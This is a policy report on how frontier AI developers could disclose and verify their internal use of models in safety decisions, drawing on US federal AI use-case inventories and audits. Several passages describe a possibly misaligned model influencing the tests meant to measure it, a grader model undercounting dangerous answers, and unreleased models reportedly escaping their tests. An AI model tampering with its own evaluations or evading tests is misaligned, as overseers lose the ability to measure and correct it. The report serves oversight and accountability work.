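# Disclosing and verifying how frontier AI developers use their own models in safety decisions

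## Internal use of AI models and the idea of an inventory

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. California's SB 53, a state law on frontier AI, has its own legal definition, but this report uses the plain sense except when discussing a law. Frontier developers sell access to their models and also use them internally to write software, run experiments and read test results, sometimes in versions that nobody outside the company has seen. Some of this work bears on whether the next model is safe to release, and outsiders mostly learn of it from remarks scattered through company documents. Developers could disclose it in a more orderly way by publishing a structured list of uses, as US federal agencies do for their own AI. The list would be useful only to the extent that its entries are complete,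 true and open to checking.

### From training to release

A developer first trains a new model on a very large body of text, then trains it further to behave as a useful assistant. Along the way, staff save copies of the model, called snapshots, and test them. Some of the copies are "helpful-only" versions without safeguards, which let testers see what the model can do when it does not refuse. The tests range from automated question sets to trials in which human experts try to get dangerous help from the model. Staff read the results and decide what to do with the model. If they release it, they normally also publish a system card, which reports the tests and safeguards. Some developers also write risk reports, which argue how much risk their models pose and do not have to accompany a release.

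Nothing in this sequence requires staff to wait for the launch before they use the model. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, defined internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, rejected the word "exclusively" because it would leave out a model that customers can buy but that may also run safety tests inside the company. They looked instead at whether a model does privileged work such as research, evaluation or the generation of training data. Their objection is a good one for the purpose of disclosure, so internal deployment here means any use of a model inside the company that developed it, whether or not the public can use it too.

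Developers have several reasons to use a model internally before releasing it. They need time to test and adjust it, and a model that can do the work of an AI researcher is very valuable to a company whose scarcest staff are AI researchers. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) expect competition to make companies reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, since a public release would speed up their rivals as well. Stix and colleagues thought companies would likely use a growing number of systems only internally, possibly for the systems' entire working life.

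The best-documented recent interval is that of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model unusually skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, early signs in training worried the company enough that it held a 24-hour internal review, its first such review for any model, before giving staff broad access to an early version. The version passed, and staff got access on 24 February 2026. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, 42 days later, which is the source of the "at least six weeks" figure in Delaney and colleagues. Anthropic judged the model's cyber skills too risky for general release, so it gave access only to a limited set of partners for defensive work.

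The period of internal use before public release is not always six weeks. Delaney and colleagues put it at roughly six months for OpenAI's GPT-4 and suspect it has been shorter for more recent models, but say the length is often unknown. The period matters because a test just before public release comes late for a model that the developer has already been using internally. The evaluation organisation METR made this argument in January 2025, in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, and asked developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest. Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview at that earlier point, though only for 24 hours.

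### How much of the work models do

Stix and colleagues quoted the International AI Safety Report of 2025, which said that "very little is publicly known about internal deployments." Developers have since begun to publish their own figures, but each figure measures something different.

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The figure counts production code that Anthropic's tracking could attribute to Claude. Company leaders had earlier put the share at 90% or more, using a looser count that included scripts and experimental code. An outside researcher doubted that claim in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* The researcher and the company leaders may partly have been counting different things, and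 Anthropic holds the records that would settle the question.

OpenAI measured its internal use of AI by comparing the working time of agents and people. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps with some independence. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI reported that by mid-August its research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the human staff's working time. OpenAI cautions that its measures cover most but not all agent use, and that the overall pace of research probably does not increase in proportion to these numbers.

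The third figure measures who is in charge of a task. Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Raj explained in *AI is now building AI* that "leads" is the second-highest step on a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI. At this step, the model completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a human supervises. The top step is full autonomy, and Anthropic did not place Claude there in any area it measured.

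These totals are a poor guide to the safety of the next model. Anthropic gives one share for its codebase, with no separate share for the code that runs safety tests. OpenAI's figures are a little more useful because it sorted its agents' output by kind of work, finding that high-level planning made up only a minimal fraction. But it measured output by volume of text, which is a poor proxy for influence, since a release may depend on a model's one-word answers of "pass" or "fail".

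### How a model comes to influence a safety decision

A safety-relevant decision is a developer's decision that affects the risk from a model, such as whether to release it, whether it has crossed a danger threshold, or whether a safeguard is adequate. People still make these decisions. OpenAI says its staff decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a model released in early 2026, Anthropic describes how it decided what level of protection the model needed. Specialist teams tested for dangerous capabilities and summarised their findings in a report. A separate internal team wrote a critique of it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then read both documents and decided.

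So the people who make the final decision rely on documents, and those documents are based on tests that a person or an AI model had to build, run and grade.

Suppose a developer asks a new model 1,000 questions about a dangerous laboratory procedure. Under the developer's rule, the model needs stronger safeguards before release if more than 200 of its answers would really help a novice. Each answer runs to several pages, and no team of biologists could read them all before the launch date, so the developer has a second model grade them. The grader marks 180 answers as helpful, executives read the figure of 18% in the staff's report, and the release goes ahead. If the grader missed one in four of the helpful answers and marked no unhelpful ones as helpful, the true count was 240, and the developer's rule should have stopped the release.

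The grader made no decisions in this example, and the executives may have been careful and sincere throughout. The error could come from a vague instruction, a weak grasp of chemistry, or misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Delaney and colleagues limit their guidance to deliberate or goal-directed misbehaviour by models and misuse by insiders, and exclude errors caused by incompetence. That limit is sensible for a guide to one class of risk, but a list of uses should cover errors of any cause, because they affect the release decision in the same way and their cause may not be known when the entry is written.

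A model can also affect a decision indirectly. For example, an ordinary computer program might grade the answers, but a model might have written or repaired that program. A safety-relevant model use is therefore any use of an AI model whose output, or whose work on a tool, feeds into a safety-relevant decision. It is harder to decide how many steps back the definition should reach, since almost everything in a company feeds into something else.

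For work on tools, Anthropic states plainly in the Opus 4.6 system card that its staff used the model extensively to debug the infrastructure for the model's own evaluation, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. The company acknowledges that a misaligned model could in this way influence the apparatus meant to measure it, and that hurried teams may accept code changes they do not fully understand. It did not think the risk significant for Opus 4.6, because it considered models trained by its current methods unlikely to have dangerous, coherent aims of their own and had found no evidence of such aims in this model. The second reason is weaker, since the search for such evidence must have relied at least partly on evaluations, and the model had helped with evaluation.

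Some of the evidence in that assessment came from Anthropic's employees. Automated tasks could no longer clearly show that Opus 4.6 fell short of one threshold, the ability to do the whole job of a junior remote researcher. Anthropic therefore relied on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could do the job with the tools then available or soon to come. A reader of the system card can tell that a model worked on the evaluation infrastructure and that one of the main conclusions depended on human opinion. The passage on time pressure omits which tests the model worked on, what it changed in them, and who checked the changes.

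### The inventory as a form of disclosure

The matter became pressing in 2026, when unreleased models at more than one developer acted outside their tests. OpenAI apparently disclosed one such case at least ten weeks after it happened, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*. Anthropic later raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures about models' behavior in cybersecurity evaluations.

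An AI use case inventory, or register, is a list in which an organisation describes each of its uses of AI by answering the same questions. The record of one use is called an entry. A system card, by contrast, describes a model and mentions the company's own uses of it where the writers see fit. If an inventory includes the question "Who checks the output?", the organisation has to answer it for every use listed, and readers can see any answer left blank.

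No law yet requires frontier developers to use this format. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that California and New York require large developers to address the risks of internal use but leave them wide discretion over what to write. Among the proposals for filling that gap, the example disclosure table of Charnock and colleagues comes close to an inventory. Developers would state which kinds of tasks they use models for internally, how long the models run without human steering, and what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. But the answers would describe a company's internal models as a group, so a developer could truthfully report that experts review most changes without disclosing whether anyone reviewed the grader in the biology test. In an inventory, developers would answer such questions separately for each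 use.

People who discuss disclosure often fail to distinguish between whether a use is on the list, whether its entry is true, and whether anyone outside the developer can tell. Suppose the developer in the example publishes this entry: a model grades the answers in the biology test, a biologist re-marks 50 of every 1,000, and the resulting score goes into the report for the release decision.

The list is complete if every use that should have an entry has one. Suppose a model also rewrote the script that collects the answers and passes them to the grader, but the engineer who asked for the rewrite considered it ordinary programming and did not list it. The list would then be incomplete even if the entry about the grader were entirely accurate, and checking that entry more closely would not reveal the omission.

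An individual entry is accurate if what it says is true. Suppose the biologist re-marked 50 answers for the first snapshot but, as the launch approached, none for the last two. If whoever filled in the form described the procedure as written, the entry is inaccurate, though nobody lied. A developer might also accurately record that no human re-marks anything, in which case the practice is bad but readers can learn that from the entry.

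Verification means confirming or refuting a statement with evidence that does not rest only on the word of whoever made it. An outsider who has only the published list cannot distinguish the developer whose biologist did the re-marking from the one whose biologist stopped, because both lists contain the same sentence. A further assurance from the developer would add detail but no independent evidence. The biologist's dated marks might show whether the re-marking was done, if someone who does not answer to the developer could examine them and had grounds to believe that nobody had written them afterwards. Omissions such as the missing script are harder to check. An outsider needs the records of one use to confirm that an entry is true, but confirming that no entry is missing requires looking in places where the list gives no reason to look.

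## What government AI inventories contain

The US federal inventory covers more topics than the other national AI registers that researchers have compared, and agencies have filled it in for several years. The officials who designed it had to decide which government uses of AI need an entry and how much to ask about each. A frontier developer would have to make the same decisions about its own uses.

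### Who reports, and what they may leave out

In December 2020, President Trump issued Executive Order 13960, which created the duty for federal agencies to keep an inventory of their AI uses. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) cites a census from that year that found 157 uses of AI across 64 of the 142 federal agencies. Congress then put the duty into statute with the Advancing American AI Act, part of the defence authorisation law for 2023. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, sets the detailed rules. Under President Biden, it did so in memorandum M-24-10 of March 2024. In April 2025, under the second Trump administration, OMB replaced that memorandum with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*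 (2025), which changed the labels for risky uses but kept the annual inventory.

The duty covers every federal agency except the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), agencies must list AI that they built, bought or obtained through a contractor, including AI embedded in a larger system, from early development to retirement. If they are unsure about a use, they should include it. They may leave out AI in national security systems and AI that carries out basic or applied research. They must still list a research use if the research aims to build an AI application for the agency, if the AI already controls or significantly influences decisions about individuals, or if the agency has agreed to move it into operation.

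Deciding which research uses belong in an inventory is hard. NASA listed 18 AI uses in 2024 and 425 in 2025. A NASA spokeswoman, quoted in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, attributed the increase to a change in reporting, with the 2025 list including research uses that the 2024 list had left out. The distinction would matter even more at a frontier developer, where building and testing models is research. A developer that copied the federal exclusion for research could argue that much of its safety testing needed no entry.

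Agencies may also leave all or part of an entry out of the public version where the law allows it, for instance under the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act. OMB does not let them withhold an entry to hide inefficiency, error or law-breaking, to avoid embarrassment, or only because the public never deals with the system. The Department of Justice explains on the page for its *AI Inventory* (2025) that it withheld some details as sensitive law enforcement information, but preferred releasing part of an entry to withholding all of it.

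Each agency's Chief AI Officer maintains its inventory. For the 2025 round, agencies had to submit their uses to OMB through an online form by 22 December and post a machine-readable file of the public entries on their websites by 28 January 2026. The administration had moved the posting deadline from 2 December after a 43-day government shutdown. The federal chief information officer told FedScoop that OMB then compiled the posted files. OMB published the combined file on the code-sharing site GitHub on 14 April, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026).

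OMB can ask an agency to report how it manages the risks of a particular system. Under its reporting instructions, OMB reviews submissions against the required data fields, but the instructions do not provide for inspecting the systems. The public file therefore consists of agencies' own accounts.

### The questions on the form

The 2025 public file has 36 columns, which Das and colleagues set beside those of earlier years. They fall roughly into these groups:

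| Subject | What the agency states |
|---|---|
| Identity | Name and ID of the use, agency and bureau, contact address, whether to withhold the entry |
| Purpose and output | Problem the AI should solve, expected benefits, outputs, topic area |
| Stage | Pre-deployment, pilot, deployed or retired; date it began operating |
| Impact | High-impact, presumed high-impact but judged not to be, or not high-impact; reasons for the second answer |
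| Technique and supplier | Type of AI, from a fixed list; whether bought, contracted or built in-house; vendor; security authorisation; any custom code |
| Data | Data used to train or test the model, personal information, demographic variables, links to datasets and privacy assessments |
| Risk management | Testing, impact assessment, potential impacts, independent review, monitoring, operator training, fail-safe, appeals, consultation |

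No inventory entry requires answers to every question. Under OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024), agencies had to report details of every individually listed use, including its name, agency, topic, purpose, expected benefits, outputs, stage and impact. The 2025 instructions contain similar basic questions and state in general terms that the required fields depend on how mature and how risky the use is. Das and colleagues worked out some of the more specific rules from the definitions that OMB publishes with the data. Agencies must answer the questions about supplier and personal information for pilots and deployed uses, and the nine risk-management questions only for deployed uses labeled high-impact. For example, the Department of Veterans Affairs listed GE Logiq E10 as deployed but not high-impact, so it had to state how it had acquired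 the system ("Vendor Purchased") but not whether anyone had assessed its impact.

Even the risk-management answers are short. Agencies answer seven of the nine questions by multiple choice and one by selecting their consultation steps from a list. Only the question about potential impacts requires a written explanation. An agency can report that an independent review took place without naming the reviewer or giving the findings.

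The documents behind these answers should contain much more. For each high-impact use, OMB requires an impact assessment that covers the AI's purpose, the quality of its data, its potential effects on the public and its costs. A reviewer who took no part in developing the AI must comment on the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk must sign it. The reviewer works in the same agency and is therefore independent only of the project team. The inventory shows that the assessment exists but not what is in it.

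OMB also cut many questions between 2024 and 2025, including those about computing resources, whether documentation was available for review, and whether the AI could make significant decisions or take significant actions without direct human involvement. It added questions about operator training and fail-safes, which partly replace the one about human involvement. But the answers do not show whether a person checks each output before it takes effect, which is one of the first things to ask about a model that grades safety tests.

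### The high-impact label

OMB defines AI as high-impact when its output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The definition covers effects on privacy, access to housing, credit or jobs, health, and critical infrastructure. Human approval of the decision does not by itself exempt a use. OMB also presumes that 15 kinds of use are high-impact, including medical diagnosis, the identification of criminal suspects, and risk assessments of foreign nationals who want to enter the country. An agency can override the presumption for a particular use if it documents its reasons.

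Besides answering questions about high-impact uses, agencies had to have seven minimum practices in place for them by 3 April 2026 or stop using the AI. These practices include testing before deployment, continued monitoring and, where appropriate, a route to appeal. Small, short pilots are exempt if the Chief AI Officer certifies them. The officer can also waive a practice if it would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations, and the agency must normally publish a summary of the waiver.

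M-24-10 set an earlier deadline of this kind for December 2024, when the labels were "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting". According to the CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* (2024), agencies had by then given one or both labels to 227 uses, and 206 uses received extensions of up to a year. The public could see these extensions because the 2024 form asked whether the agency had requested one.

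The 2025 file lists 445 high-impact uses, about 12% of the total. Veterans Affairs had 215 of them, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*. Agencies classified another 110 uses as presumed high-impact but judged not to be.

Many agencies justified that judgement by arguing that the AI was not a principal basis for the decision. Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the file at the Brookings Institution, told FedScoop that she found the definition "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, thought it much easier to tell whether an AI system is part of the decision-making process than whether it is a principal basis for the decision. Her test would work better for a frontier developer. In the earlier example of the biology test, the executives saw the grader's score as one figure in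 a staff report, so the company could claim in good faith that the report, not the grader, was the principal basis for the release.

### How large the inventory is

The combined file held 710 entries with 10 columns in 2023, 2,133 entries with 62 columns in 2024, and 3,611 entries with 36 columns in 2025. The number of entries grew 69% from 2024 to 2025. Government Executive and Global Government Forum reported 105% growth because they used a 2024 count of 1,757.

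That lower figure was an early count. OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) listed 1,757 uses on 17 December 2024, the day after the agencies' deadline. It then contained submissions from 37 agencies, but none from the departments of Justice, Transportation or Education. OMB added more entries as they came in. The Department of Justice's own file is dated 21 January 2025.

The 69% increase in entries overstates how fast federal use of AI grew. NASA accounted for 407 of the 1,478 additional entries but said its use had not changed much. The total also overstates how much AI the government was using, because only 1,818 of the 3,611 listed uses were deployed or in a pilot, and roughly 9% had already been retired.

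However, the file leaves out the most common uses. OMB considered it impractical to require an entry for every instance of off-the-shelf software, so for 20 common tasks an agency only has to certify once that it uses AI. These tasks include summarising long reports, writing first drafts and generating code. The answers go into a separate file, with one set per agency, though any high-impact use still needs its own entry. The Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) page, for instance, offers the two 2025 lists as separate downloads. In the common-task file, 37 of 45 agencies named Microsoft Copilot, but Das and colleagues point out that OMB did not ask there what data these tools handled or who oversaw them.

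The exemption is reasonable for a government department, where thousands of employees may use the same chatbot for routine work. It would be a bad rule for a frontier developer. In the biology test, a model rewrote a script, which the engineer thought of as ordinary programming. Under the exemption, that would count as "generating code", and the developer would report it only as part of a single "yes" for the whole company.

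### One entry, read closely

Entry DHS-2408 describes Hurricane Score, a high-impact AI use at the Department of Homeland Security. Das and colleagues compared the 2024 and 2025 versions of the entry and reported several of its answers.

The department says the purpose is to support "more consistent and efficient case reviews" while still assessing people individually. The output is a score, which staff treat "as one of many factors" in managing a case. That description is slightly at odds with the high-impact label, which implies that the score is a principal basis for decisions, although a decision can have more than one principal basis.

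The 2024 version listed country of origin among the demographic variables that the model used, but the 2025 version does not. In its 2025 answer on potential impacts, the department named false positives as a source of error and acknowledged that an inaccurate score could lead to stricter or more lenient requirements for an individual. In 2024 it had also named bias, and had described error analysis and performance monitoring as the remedy for both problems. The department reported in 2024 that there was an established process for contesting the outcome, but in 2025 it answered that the law precludes an appeal.

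The entry shows that the department scores individuals, that a wrong score can change what the department requires of them, and that they apparently have no right of appeal. Without the inventory, an outsider might not know to ask about the score.

The entry is much less useful for judging how good the score is. The form has no questions about how often a system errs, how many people it affects, how much weight staff give its output against other evidence, or why an agency changed an answer. Das and colleagues found no explanation for any of the revisions, so a reader cannot tell whether the department removed country of origin from the model or only from the description. The department retired Hurricane Score in a July 2026 update, three months after OMB published the combined file.

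Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (2026) criticizes the inventory's descriptions as typically one sentence long and lacking the context needed to understand them. Longer descriptions would help a reader understand what Hurricane Score is for, but judging whether it works would require error rates and case records.

### Registers in other countries

Most other governments ask for less. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) compares 8,368 records covering 72 countries by mapping their columns onto 23 common fields. The records come from national registers and international collections, and some systems appear more than once. Every register included each system's name and the organisation responsible, and most also included the type of technology, a description and the stage of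 development.

Beyond this descriptive core, the registers have little in common. Only the US inventory had a field for appeals. Only the Dutch and US registers covered risks, and only the French and US ones covered external evaluation. The US form had 21 of the 23 fields and Argentina's had five, though US agencies left more of their form blank than agencies in any other country. Das and Guha cite an OECD survey in which 35 of 36 countries used AI in government but only three reported a mandatory repository of uses.

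The United Kingdom's register is almost completely filled in but short, with 133 records when Das and Guha collected their data. Public Sector Tech Watch, an international collection, had 135 records for the UK, but Das and Guha could confirm only six matches between the two lists. Different definitions and names may explain part of the gap, but someone who read only the national register would probably miss most of the systems on the other list.

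Canada published its first federal AI register in 2025 and called it a "minimum viable product", a software term for an early version that does just enough to be usable. About 44% of its records describe systems still in development. Das and colleagues found that the register emphasised technical capability and efficiency and left out most of what a reader would need to know about staff training and human judgement. The government plans to replace the register with a second version by the end of 2026.

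## How complete and accurate government inventories are

Outsiders have checked the US federal inventory since its first year. Academic researchers looked for inventories that agencies had failed to publish, and auditors looked for wrong or blank answers. By 2026 there were also three years of entries to compare. All of these checks found serious gaps, although some of the worst figures come from only one or two departments.

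### Missing inventories and missing uses

Agencies had to post their first inventories by March 2022. For *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (2023), Lawrence, Cui and Ho searched for these inventories in October and November 2022. They looked at 220 agencies and sub-agencies that the executive order might cover and found that 168 (76%) had no inventory of their own and did not appear in a parent department's.

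Many of the 168 agencies may have had no AI to report, and the instructions did not specify whether agencies without any should publish an empty list. The researchers therefore also did a separate count of the 49 agencies where the 2020 census of federal AI uses had already identified machine learning. Of these, 23 (47%) had no published inventory. This figure is fairer, though it may still include agencies whose only uses were exempt.

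Published inventories also had omissions. The Department of Homeland Security's inventory left out the Traveler Verification Service, a facial recognition system for travellers run by the department's Customs and Border Protection agency, though it listed other AI uses at that agency. The agency is very unlikely to have been trying to hide the system, because it had published six privacy impact assessments on its biometric checks at the border and built a public website about the technology.

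The Department of Energy's inventory contained 45 uses, all from three of its offices. A fourth office had no entries, though it had claimed in 2020 to have more than 60 AI projects under way. Each of the three offices listed one person as the contact for all its uses, and Lawrence and colleagues suspect that the other offices had never given anyone the job of reporting theirs.

They blamed the gaps mostly on vague instructions and a lack of expertise, but didn't rule out weak incentives. A frontier developer has plenty of AI expertise, but it could easily repeat the Energy Department's problem if one of its teams had nobody responsible for reporting.

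Later rules did not fully solve this. Nearly half of agencies' compliance plans under the 2024 memorandum did not explain how their inventories would be comprehensive, according to a 2025 Stanford white paper by Wang and colleagues, cited by Das and colleagues.

### What federal auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared agencies' AI inventories with the information that federal guidance required. Its report *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) covers 23 civilian agencies, 20 of which reported about 1,200 current and planned uses. Five of the 20 had given comprehensive information about every use, while the other 15 had incomplete or inaccurate data.

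The figure of 15 out of 20 includes faults that vary widely in seriousness. Some agencies had not stated a use's stage of development or whether they could release its entry to the public. Two had listed uses that they later decided were not AI. The auditors also based their comparison on the uses that agencies had reported, so it was not designed to find an unlisted system like the one at the border.

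GAO recommended that all 15 agencies correct their inventories. In March 2024, the Department of Homeland Security responded with its 2023 inventory, but GAO found that gaps remained.

By then, GAO had also published an audit of that department's use of AI for cybersecurity, *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). For the 2022 inventory, the department's technology office reviewed 79 submissions from component agencies and published 21. It removed, for example, uses that a component had flagged as sensitive or that were purely research. Two of the 21 concerned cybersecurity, and GAO selected both for detailed review. In July 2023, after interviews and document requests, staff at the agency that ran the two tools told the auditors that one of them was not AI.

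The tool, Automated Scoring and Feedback, attaches a confidence score to incoming reports of cyber threats. GAO concluded that the inventory was inaccurate, but this is debatable because the technology office maintained that the tool met the executive order's broad definition of AI, and the department's own documents described it as a predictive model.

The audit is more convincing about how the department compiled its list. The technology office relied on components to submit accurate entries and did not check whether each listed use was AI. When it asked for revisions, some components did not reply. The staff who ran the scoring tool said they did not understand how to get an entry removed, and the tool was still on the public list in November 2023.

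Everyone agreed that the second tool, which detects personal information in threat reports, was AI. GAO found that the agency running it had fully implemented only four of 11 recommended management practices. The agency had not documented the sources of the tool's data or assessed their reliability. None of the ten columns in the 2023 public file covered either point, so even an accurate entry could have left readers unaware of both weaknesses.

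The department carried out all eight of the audit's recommendations by January 2025. GAO reports that, under guidance the department wrote in October 2024, each component has an inventory manager who is responsible for accuracy and must consult people with technical knowledge of each use. A central official then reviews the submissions.

### Following one use from year to year

Das and colleagues tracked individual entries across the 2023, 2024 and 2025 inventories. They first had to work out which entries described the same use, because OMB had not given uses permanent identifiers. The 2024 file had no ID column, and 704 entries in the 2025 file had no ID.

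They first paired entries from the same agency whose titles matched exactly or almost exactly, which linked 1,162 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. For the remaining entries, a program gave every possible pair a similarity score from 0 to 1, weighted 72% on title, 20% on description and 8% on bureau. An algorithm then proposed the set of one-to-one pairs with the highest total score.

One of the researchers reviewed 186 of these pairs and accepted 170. For example, "Taxpayer 90 (Palantir prototype)" and "Taxpayer 90" scored 0.51, and the reviewer accepted them as the same use. "Climate Change Assessment Tool" and "DHS Asset Assessment Tool" scored almost as high, at 0.48, but the reviewer rejected the match.

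The resulting 1,332 links cover about 62% of the 2024 entries. The other uses may have ended, merged or been renamed in ways that prevented a match. Uses that changed a lot are probably the hardest to match, so the study may understate how much the entries changed. It also relies on what agencies wrote, not on direct observation of their systems.

A blank answer can mean that an agency failed to respond or that it no longer had to. Das and colleagues therefore worked out which questions agencies had to answer for each entry in each year, and compared answers only where both years required one. This made the comparison fairer but left far fewer uses to compare on some questions. In both years, agencies had to explain how they had acquired the AI for 548 linked uses, but had to report on an impact assessment for only 26. Nine of those 26 lost their impact assessment answer in 2025, and none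 gained one.

### When the questions change

When OMB drops a question, the answers disappear from the current file even if nothing about the AI has changed. For example, only 17.2% of entries reported complete documentation in 2024, but OMB has since dropped that question, so the 2025 inventory doesn't show whether the share has improved.

A question can also remain in the inventory but yield less detailed answers. In 2023, agencies described their AI techniques in their own words, and 44.4% of entries contained an answer. In 2025, they chose from a fixed list, and the share rose to 99.3%. However, an option such as "classical machine learning" is much less informative to a specialist than some of the 2023 descriptions, which named particular methods.

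Changes in reporting format can also distort trends. The share of agencies reporting that they used commercial AI to summarise long documents rose from 39.0% to 86.7% between 2024 and 2025. The rise probably reflects both wider use and the switch to a single answer per agency.

### When the label changes

Agencies answer the risk-management questions only for deployed high-impact uses, so relabelling a use can exempt it from all of them. Of the 272 linked uses that agencies had labelled rights-impacting or safety-impacting in 2024, 228 became high-impact in 2025. Agencies presumed another 16 to be high-impact but judged that they were not, and moved 28 directly to not high-impact. These 44 uses, about one in six, left the category with the strictest reporting. The new definition does not obviously explain this, since Das and colleagues note that the new category covers the same kinds of effects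 as the two old ones.

OMB required agencies to give a written reason for the "presumed" label but not for a direct move to "not high-impact." Agencies gave no reason for 18 of the 28 direct moves. The rule is backwards, because agencies explained these moves least even though they were the larger change in label.

The reasons given for the "presumed" label were often generic. Agencies supplied them for 109 of the 110 uses with that label, but only 69 of the texts were distinct. For all 32 of its uses in the category, the Department of Justice gave the same sentence, which began "Does not produce an output that serves as a principal basis for decisions". One of the 32 was LexisNexis Accurint, a commercial records-search service. The department had described the service's outputs in identical words in 2024, when it labelled the service rights-impacting.

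Other agencies addressed the particular use. The Department of Homeland Security, for example, wrote that staff could use one tool's results only as investigative leads, not as a basis for enforcement action. This reason is relevant, but the department did not explain how its analysts weigh a match against other evidence.

Agencies also labelled similar uses differently. The Bureau of Prisons and the Office of Justice Programs, both part of the Department of Justice, each listed PATTERN, a tool that scores the risk of reoffending. Only the Office of Justice Programs classified it as high-impact. The offices may use the scores differently, but their entries do not explain the difference.

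This does not prove that agencies lowered labels to avoid questions. Some of the 2024 labels may have been too cautious, and 13 uses that had neither of the old labels moved up to high-impact. But agencies mostly did not give reasons specific to each use, which a reader would need to tell a correction from an evasion.

Many entries that kept the high-impact label were still incomplete. Agencies left the question about potential impacts blank for 102 deployed high-impact uses (44.9%), 94 of them at Veterans Affairs. Some completed answers gave little information. For a résumé-screening tool already in use, Homeland Security wrote that it would identify the potential impacts during a future assessment. Agencies reported an established training programme for the AI's operators for only 18.1% of deployed high-impact uses.

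### When new answers replace old ones

Each annual file replaces the previous one without marking what has changed. For example, Veterans Affairs reported in 2024 that the patient data used to calculate its Care Assessment Needs Score included medical conditions, laboratory results, medications and social history. It listed race or ethnicity, sex or gender, age and socioeconomic status as variables in the model, and stated that the use did not involve personally identifiable information. In 2025, the department left the questions about data, demographic variables and personally identifiable information blank. Das and colleagues found no indication that the system had changed.

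The 2024 entry was fuller, but it may not have been accurate. It is hard to see how the department could score patients from their medical records without using personally identifiable information, unless it first removed identifying details from the records. Das and colleagues measured whether answers were present and how they changed, but not whether they were true.

Most of the gains and losses in answers between 2024 and 2025 came from two departments. The Department of Justice left the question about personal information blank in every 2024 entry where it was required and in none in 2025. Veterans Affairs answered it in nearly all its 2024 entries and left it blank in all 159 in 2025. Across four questions required for the same AI uses in both years, Justice supplied 89% of the new answers and Veterans Affairs accounted for 84% of the lost ones. The quality of an entry therefore depended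 more on which department wrote it than on the kind of AI it described.

The Federation of American Scientists argues that the current administration's memorandum gives agencies more discretion, which makes consistent practice harder, especially for those with few resources. Veterans Affairs is a very large department, so a lack of resources is a less obvious explanation there, but it had by far the most high-impact uses and therefore the most questions to answer.

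Agencies sometimes reversed an answer instead of deleting it. In 2024, the Department of the Interior reported that 52 linked uses had an authority to operate, the security approval that a federal information system needs, but it later reported that they did not. The department may have changed its process or only reinterpreted the question, since the approval can belong to a larger system that contains the AI. Either way, anyone who relied on the 2024 answers now has reason to doubt them.

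Descriptions of human oversight changed too. In 2024, Veterans Affairs compared a radiology tool called Nediser to a trainee who drafts reports for a senior radiologist to review. In 2025, it wrote only that the system "always requires human in the loop", without specifying that the reviewer is a radiologist.

### Comparing inventories with independent records

Records that agencies produce for other purposes can reveal omissions, as the privacy documents about the border system did. Das and colleagues describe a more systematic attempt by Lurie and colleagues, whose *Triangulating Across US Federal AI Transparency Regimes* (2026) compared the AI inventory with system-of-records notices and information collection requests. Agencies publish the notices when they keep files that staff can look up by a person's name or other identifier, and they submit the requests when they want to gather information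 from the public.

The government produces all three sources, but under different legal duties, so a mismatch between them can be worth investigating. The main obstacle to comparing them was deciding when two documents described the same system. Lurie and colleagues found that systems were hard to track across the sources because they lacked permanent identifiers, reporting was annual, and the level of detail varied.

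Agencies can list the same activity as one entry or many, so two sources can give different totals even if neither has omitted anything. The National Taxpayers Union's *Keeping Humans in the Loop* points out that entries 18 to 49 in a GAO spreadsheet of AI uses are all chatbots for taxpayers. Another agency might have put all 32 into a single entry.

Researchers have also looked for AI-written text in government publications. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (Atkinson and O'Bryan, 2026) reports a pilot study of 3,068 documents from ten US and Chinese government-related sources. The study used Pangram, a commercial program that estimates what fraction of a text AI wrote, to compare documents from 2024 to April 2026 with a baseline from 2021, before chatbots were widely available.

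The scores were close to zero for every source in 2021. By 2026, four of the ten sources had statistically significant signs of AI writing. The average flagged fraction was 5% for the US sources (95% confidence interval 1% to 11%) and 7% for the Chinese sources (2% to 12%).

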